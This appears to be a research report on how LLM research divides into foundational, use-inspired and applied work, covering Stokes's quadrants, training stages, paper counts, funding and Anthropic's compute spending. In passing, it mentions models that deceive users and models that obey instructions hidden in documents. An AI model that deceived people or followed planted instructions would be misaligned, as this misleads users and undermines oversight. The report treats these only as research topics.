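# Foundational and use-inspired research on large language models, and whether it leads to artificial general intelligence

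## Basic, applied and use-inspired research, and how a language model is made

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Its developers then usually train it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs. Some research on these models is meant to understand or improve them in general, and some starts from a particular use, such as writing software or keeping medical records. People in the field disagree about how much effort each kind deserves, and more sharply about whether the work as a whole leads to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that matches people across most or all kinds of mental work.

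The vocabulary for this dispute comes from American science policy, mostly from Vannevar Bush in 1945 and Donald Stokes in 1997. Some of the confusion in today's arguments about LLMs comes from that older vocabulary.

### Bush's line and Stokes's boxes

Bush was an engineer who ran the US government's Office of Scientific Research and Development during the Second World War. In November 1944 President Roosevelt asked him how the country should support science in peacetime. Bush (1945), in *Science the Endless Frontier*, divided research into basic and applied. Basic research "is performed without thought of practical ends" and produces general knowledge of nature. This knowledge bears on many practical problems but may not completely solve any one of them, and applied research provides the complete answers. Bush called basic research the "pacemaker of technological progress". He argued that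 companies would pay to apply knowledge, because that earns money, but would neglect basic research, so the government had to fund it, mainly in universities.

Later readers simplified Bush's account into the linear model, in which basic research leads to applied research, then to development and then to products. That is a little unfair to Bush, who granted in the opening chapter of *Science the Endless Frontier* that much government research was "intermediate in character" between basic and applied.

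Stokes, a political scientist, admired what Bush's report had done for American science but thought its picture of research was incomplete. He built his case in *Completing the Bush Model* on Louis Pasteur. The mature Pasteur wanted to understand disease and fermentation at the most fundamental level, and he took his problems from sick silkworms, anthrax in sheep and spoiled wine. A single point on a line from basic to applied research can't represent him, because he belongs at both ends. Placing him in the middle would wrongly suggest that he was lukewarm about both goals.

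Stokes therefore folded the line at its midpoint to make two axes. One shows whether the research is inspired by a search for fundamental understanding, and the other whether it is inspired by considerations of use. The answer on each axis is yes or no.

| | Does not consider use | Considers use |
|---|---|---|
| **Seeks fundamental understanding** | Pure basic research (Bohr) | Use-inspired basic research (Pasteur) |
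| **Does not seek it** | No name | Pure applied research (Edison) |

Niels Bohr had no immediate use in mind when he worked out his model of the atom. Thomas Edison gave his staff no time to ask what their discoveries meant. One night he heated a filament in a vacuum, noticed an odd electrical effect, wrote it down and went back to working on the light bulb. Stokes repeats a remark by the historian Nathan Rosenberg that Edison might have shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the electron if he had stopped to think about the effect. Stokes chose not to name the fourth box and said only that it was not empty.

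Stokes's boxes also conflict with the idea that progress flows only from basic science to technology. James Watt built his steam engine before anyone had stated the laws of thermodynamics, and the engine contributed a good deal to that science. Stokes instead pictured understanding and technology as two loosely coupled paths, each sometimes advancing alone and sometimes pushing the other, with use-inspired basic research often linking them. He also criticized Bush's economic argument. Bush had warned that a nation depending on others for basic science would fall behind in industry, yet the same report credited nineteenth-century American industrial growth to borrowed European science.

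*Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997), Stokes's book-length version of the argument, won a large following among people who fund research, perhaps too large. By 2014 Crim, then assistant director for mathematical and physical sciences at the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US agency that pays for much university science, felt he had to defend Bohr's box. *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) recounts that he warned against forcing all basic research into Pasteur's quadrant and wrote that looking for near-term payoffs is "a human trait".

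### Two meanings of "use-inspired"

Stokes defines use-inspired research as a kind of basic research, so it must seek fundamental understanding. Without that aim, research motivated by use is purely applied, the category he associates with Edison. Funders and researchers often drop this requirement and call any research that starts from an application "use-inspired".

Smith and Baru both worked for the Convergence Accelerator, an NSF programme. *NSF Convergence Approach to Transition Basic Research into Practice* (Smith and Baru, 2020) describes the programme's "use-inspired" research as a way to build on basic discoveries and deliver tangible solutions faster. In that description, understanding comes first and the programme then puts it into practice, which is close to the linear model that Stokes wanted to replace.

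NSF's *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes* (2023), a call for proposals worth about $100 million, is more careful but has the same problem. It cites Stokes in a footnote and defines foundational AI research as a search for theory and methods "independent of any particular domain of application". Use-inspired AI research works within a domain and aims both to advance AI and to solve that domain's problems. The call excludes projects that merely apply known techniques, as Stokes would have wished. But it presents "foundational" and "use-inspired" as a pair, then a few sentences later describes use-inspired work as an expected form of foundational work. A reader who remembers only the pair will think the two are opposites.

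This matters when people argue about how much research is of each kind. Two researchers can agree that most work on LLMs is use-inspired but mean different things by it. One may mean that practical problems are leading the field to deep questions, and the other that hardly anyone is asking deep questions.

The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, which governments follow when they compile official statistics on research spending, defines basic research as having no particular application in view and applied research as aimed primarily at a specific practical goal. By these definitions, much of Pasteur's work on rabies would probably count as applied. The manual also has a less strict category, "oriented basic research", which has a direction but no specific use, such as work on energy-saving technologies in general. It warns that basic research, applied research and development do not have to come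 in that order.

Researchers also still use a single line from basic to applied to measure papers. *Asymmetric Impact of Basic Scientists during Applied Shift* (2025) used LLM annotations to score where each scientific paper falls on that line. Such a score is convenient for tracking shifts over time, but it has no proper place for a paper that is both strongly basic and strongly applied. Stokes made the same objection to the single line, using Pasteur as his example.

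From here on, *foundational research* means work meant to understand or improve LLMs in general, for example their architecture, training, reasoning or evaluation. *Use-inspired research* takes its questions from a practical use and also seeks general understanding, as in Stokes. *Applied research* puts existing models to a use without seeking general understanding. This definition of foundational research is wider than Bohr's box. For example, an engineer who finds a trick that makes every training run cheaper may not care why it works. Stokes would probably have put that work in Edison's box, but it counts as foundational here because its benefit does not depend on any one use.

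### How a language model is made

An LLM reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of LLMs across academic disciplines, defines the models by their basic task of estimating how probable each possible next token is, given the text so far.

The first and broadest training stage, *pretraining*, consists of that task repeated over an enormous body of text. For its Claude Fable 5 model, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists publicly available information from the internet, other public and private datasets, and synthetic data. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the standard objective, which is to make the observed text as probable as possible, token by token. Written as a quantity to reduce, and averaged over a text of T tokens, it is

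L = −(1/T) · Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token that actually comes at position t. If the model gave that token a probability of one half, it adds about 0.69 to the sum; at nine tenths it adds only about 0.11. The average, measured on text the model has not seen, is the *pretraining loss*, and lower is better. Training adjusts the network's weights (its internal numbers, often hundreds of billions of them) a little at a time to bring the loss down. Nothing in the formula refers to translation, medicine or code. Whatever the model picks up about those subjects, it picks up because it helps to predict text about them.

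A pretrained model continues text, which isn't always helpful. Given a question, it may answer it or add five more, as if continuing an exam paper. *Post-training* turns the model into an assistant. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example requests paired with good responses. The formula is almost the same as in pretraining, except that only the response tokens count.

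The next stage is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answer people would prefer, and the LLM learns to produce answers that this second network scores highly. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a program checks the LLM's work, for example by comparing its answer to a maths problem with the known answer or by running tests on its code. In one common version, the model attempts the same problem several times. If two of eight attempts succeed, the update makes the steps in those two more likely and the steps in the other six less likely.

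If every attempt fails, that method has nothing to reinforce. This is probably part of why the stages depend on each other so much. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which the same reinforcement learning recipe greatly improved the reasoning of one model family, Qwen, and failed entirely on another, Llama. The results differed because Qwen had earlier been trained on a lot of text rich in reasoning and already sometimes corrected its own mistakes, which the reward could strengthen. Many developers now add a stage between pretraining and post-training, called *midtraining*, largely to prepare the model in this way.

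*Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) describes how the later stages of training fit together for one small model. The developers first fine-tuned the model in three steps, on longer and longer texts. In the first step, 82.7% of the training material was scientific and mathematical reasoning and 5.7% was records of agents at work. By the last step, the share of agent records had risen to 68.9%. The developers then used reinforcement learning, first on human preferences, then on reasoning, and finally on agent tasks.

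*Inference* means running the finished model. The model produces one token, the software adds it to the text, and the process repeats with the longer text. The weights normally stay fixed throughout.

An *agent* is an LLM inside a loop that gives it access to tools. The model writes a command, for instance to search the web or run a test. Surrounding software, often called a harness, carries out the command and adds the result to the text the model reads next. This simple loop can run for a long time. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a model that can work for days on loosely specified engineering problems and coordinate more than a thousand subordinate agents.

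Training on hard reasoning problems was not enough to make at least one model a good agent, and it also needed to see tool use during pretraining. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that an early version of the model, trained on such problems with no examples of tool use, fell well behind a comparable Qwen model on most agent tests after the same introductory agent training. Adding records of tool use to pretraining closed most of the gap, and reinforcement learning then ran more stably and reached a higher level.

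### Five hard cases

The main complaint against the boxes is that they sort research by what the researchers wanted. *RIP*, an Issues in Science and Technology essay on the basic/applied dichotomy, objects that researchers' motives at the time are a poor guide to what the work will turn out to do. Its leading example is the transistor, for which three physicists at Bell Labs received the Nobel Prize in 1956. They had to invent a device to demonstrate the effect they discovered, and both the device and the effect led to decades of further research. The essay favors tracing how "discovery" and "invention" feed each other over about fifty years.

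According to a LessWrong post that borrows the title of Stokes's book, *Pasteur's Quadrant*, the distinction matters most when researchers are seeking funding for a proposal. At that stage, only its aims can be judged. Once the work is done, it makes sense to classify it by both aim and effect. By effect, work is foundational (Bohr's box) if its results serve LLMs in general, applied (Edison's) if they serve one use, and use-inspired (Pasteur's) if they clearly do both.

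| Work | Box by aim | Box by later effect |
|---|---|---|
| The transformer | Pasteur, leaning towards Edison | Bohr |
| Training on human feedback | Bohr or Pasteur | Pasteur |
| Coding agents | Mostly Edison | Pasteur |
| An LLM fine-tuned for medical notes | Edison | Edison, with rare exceptions |
| Interpretability | Bohr or Pasteur | Mostly Bohr so far |

Researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a network design, in a 2017 paper called *Attention Is All You Need*. The leading translation systems of the time read a sentence one word after another, so each step of the computation had to wait for the one before. For every token, the transformer computes how much weight to give each other token and mixes in information from them according to those weights. During training it does this for all positions at once, which suits modern chips very well. The paper's main tests were translation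 from English into German and into French, with a smaller one on parsing the grammar of English sentences.

The transformer was designed for translation, but nothing in its mechanism depends on translation. Its origin in a practical problem and its general method put the work in Pasteur's box, though someone who reads "fundamental understanding" strictly could argue for Edison's, because the paper shows that the design works far better than it explains why. Developers soon kept only the half of the design that generates text and trained it to predict the next token. That approach became the basis of nearly all LLMs. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* calls the transformer a product of basic research that industry absorbed almost immediately. That label fits the transformer's later, general use better than its origin in translation.

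The case also fits poorly with Bush's view that ordinary industrial laboratories seldom made satisfactory progress in basic science. He allowed for notable exceptions, but a whole field depends on this one. Brookings concludes that universities and companies are unlikely to settle into Bush's division of labour in AI, because basic and applied work overlap too much.

**Training on human feedback** went in the other direction, from a general question to a product. Some goals are easy to recognise but hard to write down as a formula. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed that people could teach a simulated robot to do a backflip by repeatedly choosing the better of two short video clips. The backflip had no industrial use, but the researchers did care about making future AI systems do what people intend. Anyone who counts that as a use would class the work with Pasteur's rather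 than Bohr's. A few years later OpenAI applied the method to LLMs so that they would follow instructions, and it became a routine step in making chat assistants. It also remains a general technique and a subject of research. Its aim and effect differed because the method needed a capable language model before it could become a product, and there wasn't one in 2017.

Coding agents began as applied research, as close to Edison's as anything in the field. Companies build them because programmers will pay for them. But coding has begun to change how developers build the underlying models. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models, both general-purpose and specialised, now go through midtraining, and it gives a full recipe for this stage. Ordinary pretraining uses short texts and includes almost no examples of agents at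 work, but a coding agent has to find its way around a whole software project. The NVIDIA team therefore trained models on much longer documents, mostly real code repositories and records of proposed changes to them, with records of agents' work making up 10% of the data.

After midtraining on 500 billion tokens of this data and then fine-tuning, the smaller of their two models solved 64.5% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test based on real software bugs. With the same fine-tuning but no midtraining, it solved 60.7%. On a multilingual version of the test, midtraining raised the score from 55.8% to 62.8%. In a shorter trial without the agents' records, the gain on SWE-bench Verified fell to less than one point, so most of the benefit there came from those records, which were a small part of the data.

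These gains of a few points on software tests are weak evidence about language models in general. Another of the study's results may apply more widely. Quick measurements of a model before post-training did not reliably predict how good it would be afterwards, so Singhal and colleagues had to run the post-training each time to find out. This is a finding about how to do research on LLMs, and it came from an effort to build better coding tools. The study therefore belongs in Pasteur's box by its effect, and arguably by its aim too. Coding agents can also serve as research tools, a larger matter discussed later.

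**An LLM fine-tuned for medical notes** is the most straightforward of the five. A hospital might train an existing model on a few thousand examples so that it turns dictation into tidy records. The aim is applied, and the effect probably is too. The OECD manual might not count the project as research, however useful it is to the hospital, because the manual excludes adapting or customising available knowledge when nobody is trying to extend the state of the art.

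The hospital project could still produce a general result about LLMs. For example, the staff might notice that the retrained model has become worse at arithmetic, and someone might work out why narrow training damages unrelated skills. Edison made a similar chance discovery while working on his filament, but did not pursue it. Most hospital projects would also have to move on, because they have no budget for the extra research. Advocates of application-driven machine learning think such research deserves more credit than it gets.

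**Interpretability** is the study of which patterns inside a trained network stand for which ideas, and which computations lead to a given answer. It seems to fit Bohr's box, research driven purely by curiosity, though the object it studies is man-made. Stokes described an earlier case of this. Irving Langmuir became fascinated by the surfaces of electronic components made by General Electric, which were of a kind no scientist had seen before the technology produced them. His work on them won a Nobel Prize and laid the basis for valuable patents.

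Many interpretability researchers also have a practical aim, which is to catch models that deceive their users or have learned dangerous behavior. Because they have no specific product in view, their work fits the OECD's "oriented basic research" fairly well, and Stokes would place it in Pasteur's quadrant. Judged by its effects, most of this work has so far been foundational. It has added more to researchers' understanding of models than to the products customers use, though developers do use some of the methods in safety testing. Readers sometimes can't tell the aim from the paper, because two people can run the same experiment on the same network, one out of curiosity and the other out of worry, and publish indistinguishable results.

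## What published research on language models works on

Nobody seems to have sorted the whole literature on LLMs into foundational, use-inspired and applied work. Researchers have counted the papers, grouped them by topic and checked whether the authors work at universities or companies. In software engineering, one team also sorted papers by what they do with AI. Together, these counts suggest that LLM papers lean towards work on the models themselves at general machine-learning conferences and towards uses at other conferences. The percentages depend heavily on how each team defined an LLM paper.

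### How many papers there are

*Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the broadest count. The team collected 168,331 papers from 77 leading computer science conferences held between 2019 and 2024. They were concerned that a keyword search would miss papers without the expected words, so they used a small LLM, Llama 3.1 8B, to judge from each title and abstract whether the paper was related to LLMs. It identified 16,193 papers. The yearly number rose from 503 in 2019 to 2,027 in 2022 and 7,109 in 2024. The team does not report testing the model's accuracy.

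By 2024, LLM papers made up more than 60% of the papers at language-processing conferences, around 20% at machine-learning conferences and about 10% at computer systems conferences. Theory conferences had the lowest share, and Xia and colleagues take this as a sign that theoretical work on LLMs has barely begun. That goes a little beyond their data, because their "theory" category consists of conferences on subjects such as algorithms, and researchers might well send theoretical results about LLMs to machine-learning conferences instead.

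*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, June 2026) is the most recent count of papers by topic at the main machine-learning conferences. It used software to extract keywords from 80,814 papers published up to 2025 at three general machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR), one on language (ACL) and one on computer vision (CVPR). Until 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had a keyword containing "language model". There were 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025, almost 19% of that year's 19,800 papers.

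The two studies give very different figures for ACL. Xia and colleagues put the LLM share there above 60% in 2024. For 2025, Khanbayov and Kurban count 447 of ACL's 4,547 papers with "large language models" as a topic, just under 10%. The field obviously did not lose interest in LLMs within a year, so the gap probably comes from how the studies classify papers. An LLM asked whether a paper is "related to" LLMs will probably say yes to most papers that use one, while the topic label covers only papers in which the phrase is prominent. Within the later study, the exact label covers 1,296 papers in 2025, about a third of those with a keyword containing "language model".

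*Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025) found the same problem with AI papers in general when it compared a keyword search with an LLM that read the full texts. The keyword search missed 5,312 papers that the LLM counted as AI research and included 2,254 that the LLM rejected. The comparison treats the LLM's classification as correct, so it measures disagreement between the two methods better than it measures error.

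The counts do show the rise happening at the same time. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, used the strictest rule, counting only papers with "LLM" or "large language model" in the title. At AAAI, another large AI conference, he found one in 2022, two in 2023, 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025.

### Methods at some conferences, uses at others

*A Bibliometric Review of Large Language Models Research from 2017 to 2023* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to divide the literature by subject and is now mostly of historical interest. It analysed 5,527 publications. Software grouped them into 200 topics, and two of the researchers sorted the topics into themes by hand. Algorithms and language tasks made up 54%, social and humanitarian applications 25%, and medical and engineering applications 18%. Critical studies of LLMs and work on computing infrastructure each made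 up less than 2%.

The theme covers particular tasks, such as translation and sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive or negative), as well as general methods, so its 54% is not the foundational share. The same two tasks also appear under social and humanitarian applications. The collection ended in February 2023, when ChatGPT was less than three months old, so many of the papers must concern earlier models such as Google's BERT, which was one of the search terms.

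In a newer study, Xia and colleagues used software to group the abstracts of the 16,193 papers they studied into 50 clusters, had an LLM name each cluster, and then looked at the ten most common topics at nine conferences. At NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, researchers mostly worked on the transformer design and on making models cheaper to train and run. Some compressed models or stored their weights less precisely, and others found ways to fine-tune a model by changing only a few of its weights. This work is foundational in the broad sense used in this report. Research at the language conferences was more mixed and included much work on pretraining, reasoning and evaluation.

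Specialized conferences had quite different topics. At CHI, which covers how people interact with computers, researchers studied ways of prompting LLMs and the ethics of using them. At ASE, a software engineering conference, they used LLMs to write, repair and test code. At ICRA, a robotics conference, they connected LLMs to robots and self-driving cars. Some of this contrast comes from the conferences' rules about which topics they accept.

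The history of AAAI shows how much those rules matter. Senator describes how its meetings in the early 1980s mixed research papers with papers about applications. Many of the application papers were on expert systems, which are programs built from rules supplied by human specialists. In 1989 the organisers set up a separate conference for applications already in use. A count of papers at the main conference alone would then have shown applied work on expert systems disappearing, though most of it had moved to the new conference. At the applications conference in 2025, four of the nine papers on deployed systems mentioned LLMs in their titles.

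Clustering also assigns only one topic to a paper with two aims. For example, the NVIDIA work on midtraining for coding agents also produced a general finding about how to evaluate base models. It might end up under software engineering or training methods, depending on which words dominated its abstract.

Several general topics grew quickly between 2024 and 2025 at the five conferences that Khanbayov and Kurban studied. Papers labelled "reasoning" rose from 47 to 216, and those on mechanistic interpretability from 27 to 100. Papers on scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate a model's loss to its size, data and computing power, rose from 19 to 63. Topics closer to products grew at similar rates. Papers on retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches documents for the model to consult before it answers, rose from 22 to 97.

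The number of papers on some older, narrower tasks has stopped growing. ACL papers on neural machine translation, for example, peaked at 64 in 2019 and have been flat since 2022. Interest in translation may not have fallen, because a researcher who would once have built a translation system may now test a general model on translation, and that paper is counted as an LLM paper.

Testing has become a large part of the literature. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval*, used an LLM to extract the contents of 104,482 papers from 22 conferences. Papers presenting benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, rose from about 10% of the total in 2022 to about 18% in 2025, though the data for 2025 is incomplete. Most of the top themes in these papers involve LLMs. Benchmarks are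 hard to classify as foundational or applied because they include both tests of general reasoning, which are foundational, and tests of specific tasks such as summarising X-ray reports, which are probably applied.

### What software engineering researchers do with AI

*Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (Saghi, Sabouri and Chattopadhyay, 2026) comes closest to a proper division of papers by purpose, but it covers only software engineering. It started with all 4,790 research papers from three leading conferences in that field between 2018 and 2026, except for one 2026 conference whose papers were not yet out. A keyword search found 2,009 candidates, and removing those that mentioned AI only in passing left 1,939 papers in which AI was a central method or the object of study. Not all of these concern LLMs, since the sample goes back to 2018, but by 2025 about 79% of the AI papers did.

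They gave each paper one of three labels according to its main contribution:

- *Apply*: the paper uses or adapts AI for a software engineering task, such as repairing bugs.
- *Service*: it evaluates, describes or improves AI for such work, or provides data and tools for it.
- *Interrogate*: it questions the assumptions or direction of current AI, tests it against the needs of software engineering, or develops an alternative.

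The researchers fixed the rules in advance, and a model then applied them to each title and abstract, recording its evidence and reasons. If a paper fit *Interrogate* and another label equally well, the rule was to choose *Interrogate*, to avoid undercounting the rarest category.

| Share of AI papers | 2018–2022 | 2023–2026 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply | 82.1% | 72.4% | 75.5% |
| Service | 14.3% | 22.9% | 20.2% |
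| Interrogate | 3.5% | 4.7% | 4.3% |
| Number of papers | 621 | 1,318 | 1,939 |

Fewer than 5% of the papers question the approach or develop an alternative, and most of those are critiques. Only ten papers in the sample rethink the approach or try to build foundations from software engineering's own knowledge, such as the formal meaning of programs.

Unlike most teams that use a model to label papers, Saghi and colleagues checked the model's labels against people's. Two people separately labelled a sample, and they agreed on 86.4% of the 88 AI papers with complete labels. The model agreed with each of them on between 83.0% and 86.4%, so it was about as consistent as a second person. These percentages slightly overstate the agreement, because a coder who answered *Apply* every time would be right for about three papers in four. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, with 1 meaning perfect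 agreement and 0 meaning no better than chance. It was 0.68 between the two people and between 0.59 and 0.68 between them and the model. On a further 350 papers it was 0.72. This is good enough to trust the broad proportions, but it is little evidence about *Interrogate*, because at a rate of 4.3% only about four of the 88 papers would be expected to have that label.

The 75.5% does not measure applied research in the sense used here, because nearly all the *Apply* papers adapt or extend an AI technique rather than simply run an existing model on a new task. As Saghi and colleagues point out, the label covers both thin wrappers around someone else's model and substantial new methods, and a title and abstract often don't show which of these a paper contains. Some of those papers surely belong in Pasteur's quadrant. About three quarters of the *Service* papers study how AI behaves, which could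 be foundational if the findings hold outside programming. Software engineering is also a practical field, so the same labels applied to a year of NeurIPS papers would probably give a very different split.

The team also judged that 92.6% of the AI papers since 2023 address a problem already in the earlier literature, such as generating tests. Of the 90 papers with a new problem, 50 concern the reliability or security of LLMs and agents, for instance models that invent facts or obey instructions hidden in a document. The technology itself created these problems, as electronic components once created new surfaces for Langmuir to study. No human checked this part of the labelling.

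It is less clear that AI is crowding out other work. AI papers grew from 13.1% of the three conferences' output in 2018 to 54.7% in 2025, but the conferences also grew. They published about 222 more papers a year in 2023–2025 than in 2018–2022. AI papers made up 207 of that increase, and the number of other papers rose slightly. At one of the three, FSE, other papers fell by about 38 a year, more than AI papers increased. Without data on rejected submissions, nobody can tell whether AI papers displaced other papers there or researchers wrote fewer of them.

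Many people in the field are nevertheless uneasy. In one survey, 98 of 244 respondents brought up AI in answer to questions that did not mention it, and one complained about papers of the type "LLM/Agent for XYZ". But when respondents named one change the community should make, only 7% of the answers mentioned AI. The respondents chose to take part, so they may not be typical.

### How public funders draw the line

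The US National Science Foundation's call for AI research institutes, described earlier, distinguishes advancing AI from merely using it, so foundational and use-inspired research both qualify. In May 2023 the government announced $140 million for seven of these institutes, according to Eastwood in *Study: Industry now dominates AI research*, an article from MIT's business school. That total can't be split neatly into foundational and use-inspired funding, because an institute for AI in farming, say, would have to contribute to both AI and farming.

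The sums are also small compared with what companies spend. Eastwood reports that US agencies other than the Department of Defense provided $1.5 billion for academic AI research in 2021, about as much as Google spent on its DeepMind laboratory in 2019.

*An Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in NIH-Funded Research* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) covers a much larger sample but divides it differently, by stage of work. The study used an LLM to screen 58,746 projects from the 2025 fiscal year funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American public medical research. The LLM identified 9,363 projects (15.9%) in which AI played a substantial part. Of these, 79.0% were at the research or development stage, and 14.7% were using AI in clinics or otherwise implementing it.

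The 79% describes how far NIH's AI projects are from patients, not how much of the money goes to basic research on AI. The screening accepted both projects that develop AI methods and projects that apply them, without separating the two. A team that trains a standard model to predict how a cancer will respond to treatment may learn a lot about cancer without adding to general knowledge about AI. The study reports a share for new methods only among 536 projects on health disparities, where it was 8.8%, or about 47 projects. Those projects are too unusual to represent the rest. For example, they made almost no use of medical imaging, which is common in cancer research.

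The NIH study also shows how much human review can change automatic labels. The first pass put 41.5% of the AI projects under "Other" for disease area. After the researchers reviewed the results and revised the rules, that share fell to 17.7%.

There is some evidence that funders support the kind of research they say they want to support. *Asymmetric Impact of Basic Scientists during Applied Shift* scores papers on a scale from most basic to most applied, and the scores of papers funded by NSF, NASA and the US energy and defence departments broadly match each agency's stated priorities. The comparison covers all of science, however, so it does not show how any of these agencies divides its LLM spending between basic and applied research.

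### Who writes the papers and who builds the models

Universities lead in number of LLM papers. In the ranking by Xia and colleagues, Google was first or second among institutions every year from 2019 to 2023. By 2024, Tsinghua University and several other Asian universities had moved to the top.

Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, studied AI as a whole, using the AI category of arXiv, where researchers post papers, often before peer review. The category received 12,520 papers in 2021 and 44,832 in 2025. They used an LLM to classify each paper as coming from universities, companies or both, based on the authors' affiliations and, where those were unclear, their email addresses. The classification was correct for 93 of the 100 papers they checked by hand.

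It could not place 16,462 of the 2025 papers at all. For each year, the researchers therefore inspected 50 of the unplaced papers and divided the rest in the same proportions. Their adjusted figures come out like this:

| Authors | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Universities only | 8,056 (64%) | 28,541 (64%) |
| Companies only | 1,131 (9%) | 3,911 (9%) |
| Both | 3,332 (27%) | 12,380 (28%) |

The number of papers more than tripled, but the shares hardly changed. Year-to-year changes are less reliable. For example, the adjusted number of company papers doubled between 2023 and 2024, but the unadjusted number rose by only 56%. Much of the difference comes from the hand-checked samples, which contained about three company papers in 2023 and seven in 2024.

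Maganur and Kejriwal also asked whether universities and companies write together as often as chance would predict. Suppose a fraction *a* of all authors are academics and a fraction *i* work for companies. If authors teamed up at random, the probability that a paper with *k* authors included at least one of each would be

P = 1 − (1 − a)ᵏ − (1 − i)ᵏ + (1 − a − i)ᵏ

If coauthors were chosen at random from a pool with four academics for every company researcher, two thirds of five-author papers would be mixed, meaning they would include both groups. The researchers divided the actual share of mixed papers by the share expected from random coauthorship. The ratio was usually between 0.23 and 0.37, and between roughly 0.33 and 0.47 after they reassigned the unplaced papers.

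They suggest that the high cost of computing keeps the two groups apart and that the boom in generative AI may be making the division worse. The low ratio on its own is weak evidence for this. Researchers don't choose co-authors at random from the whole world, so two distant universities would probably have a low ratio too. The boom also does not seem to have created the division, since the ratio was about as low in 2021, before ChatGPT, and has shown no lasting trend since.

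Counting preprints introduces its own bias. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026), which examines how scientists use AI, excludes preprints because AI research is overrepresented among them. Excluding them also has a drawback, because important results in this field often appear first as preprints.

Xue and colleagues describe the 22 conferences they studied roughly as many people would expect, with universities doing the basic research and companies the applied. They give examples but no numbers, and not all the examples fit this division. Microsoft's specialities include mathematical reasoning in LLMs, which is a fairly fundamental subject. Tsinghua's include knowledge distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one and is useful mainly because small models cost less to run.

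Companies, however, build most of the leading models. The 2023 research that Eastwood describes, by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, found that companies built the largest AI models of the year 96% of the time and produced 91% of the leading benchmarks. The United Nations University reported that over 90% of notable models in 2025 came from industry. That year, companies working without universities wrote about 9% of the AI papers on arXiv, and their share was a little over a third when papers they wrote with universities were included.

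The number of papers is a poor guide to influence, because a count gives the paper that introduced the transformer the same weight as one that nobody cites. Ahmed also worries that companies influence what universities study by setting benchmarks. If he is right, some of the university papers in these counts pursue goals that companies chose.

Counts of papers also miss companies' unpublished research, which is probably growing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, number of weights, dataset size or training time of several of their most expensive systems, according to UNU. Much of the work behind such systems, on how to choose data or keep a huge training run stable, would count as foundational if the companies published it. The counts therefore understate foundational research at companies, and outsiders can't estimate from papers by how much.

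The number of papers published on a subject is a poor measure of how much effort went into it. Xue and colleagues converted the computing power reported in papers into hours on a standard chip. They found that research on compression and interpretability produced many papers with relatively little computing, while some work on agents used a great deal and produced few.

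## How AI companies split computing power between research and products

*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and related infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That is about 70 times the $140 million that the US government announced in 2023 for seven AI research institutes. Many universities study small models, but most foundational work on the largest ones has to happen inside companies that can afford it. Counts of papers miss the work these companies don't publish, so their spending is a useful check on those counts.

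The industry calls computing power *compute*. *R&D compute* goes into experiments, data generation and training. Most of the rest goes into inference for customers.

### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026 as part of a plan to go public. In the first half of the year, it spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure and had revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that most of the compute and infrastructure money went to R&D and that less than a third, by one estimate, went to serving customers.

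Any figure for how a company splits computing power between research and products probably has to be an estimate, because the same chips can be used for both. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes software that Anthropic built to assign work to different kinds of chips across several cloud providers. The company has committed at least $542 billion to future capacity and can presumably decide later how much of that capacity to use for research.

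A third of the first-half expense is just under $3 billion, so the compute for serving customers cost less than 19 cents per dollar of revenue. The year before, it seems to have cost 60 cents. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $2.7 billion on inference and $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025, against revenue of $4.5 billion.

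Some of the fall may be real, since companies keep finding cheaper ways to run their models. But Epoch AI had no direct figure for inference spending, so it took a reported gross margin of 40% and assumed that the other 60% of revenue all went on inference. Some of that 60% may have covered other costs of providing the service. Epoch AI calls its Anthropic estimates somewhat speculative.

The 2025 total is better supported than the split. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, reports that Anthropic spent $4.381 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2025. If the full-year total was $6.8 billion, Anthropic spent about $2.4 billion in the last quarter, which is consistent with the roughly $3.3 billion it spent in the first quarter of 2026.

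The expense then rose from $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $9.863 billion in the third, and from about 48% of revenue to the 58% reported by Dina (2026) in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*. Anthropic blamed the lower margin mainly on $5 billion of short-term compute, which costs more. So a company's compute bill can grow faster than its computing, and dollar figures from different quarters are an imperfect guide to how much research it did.

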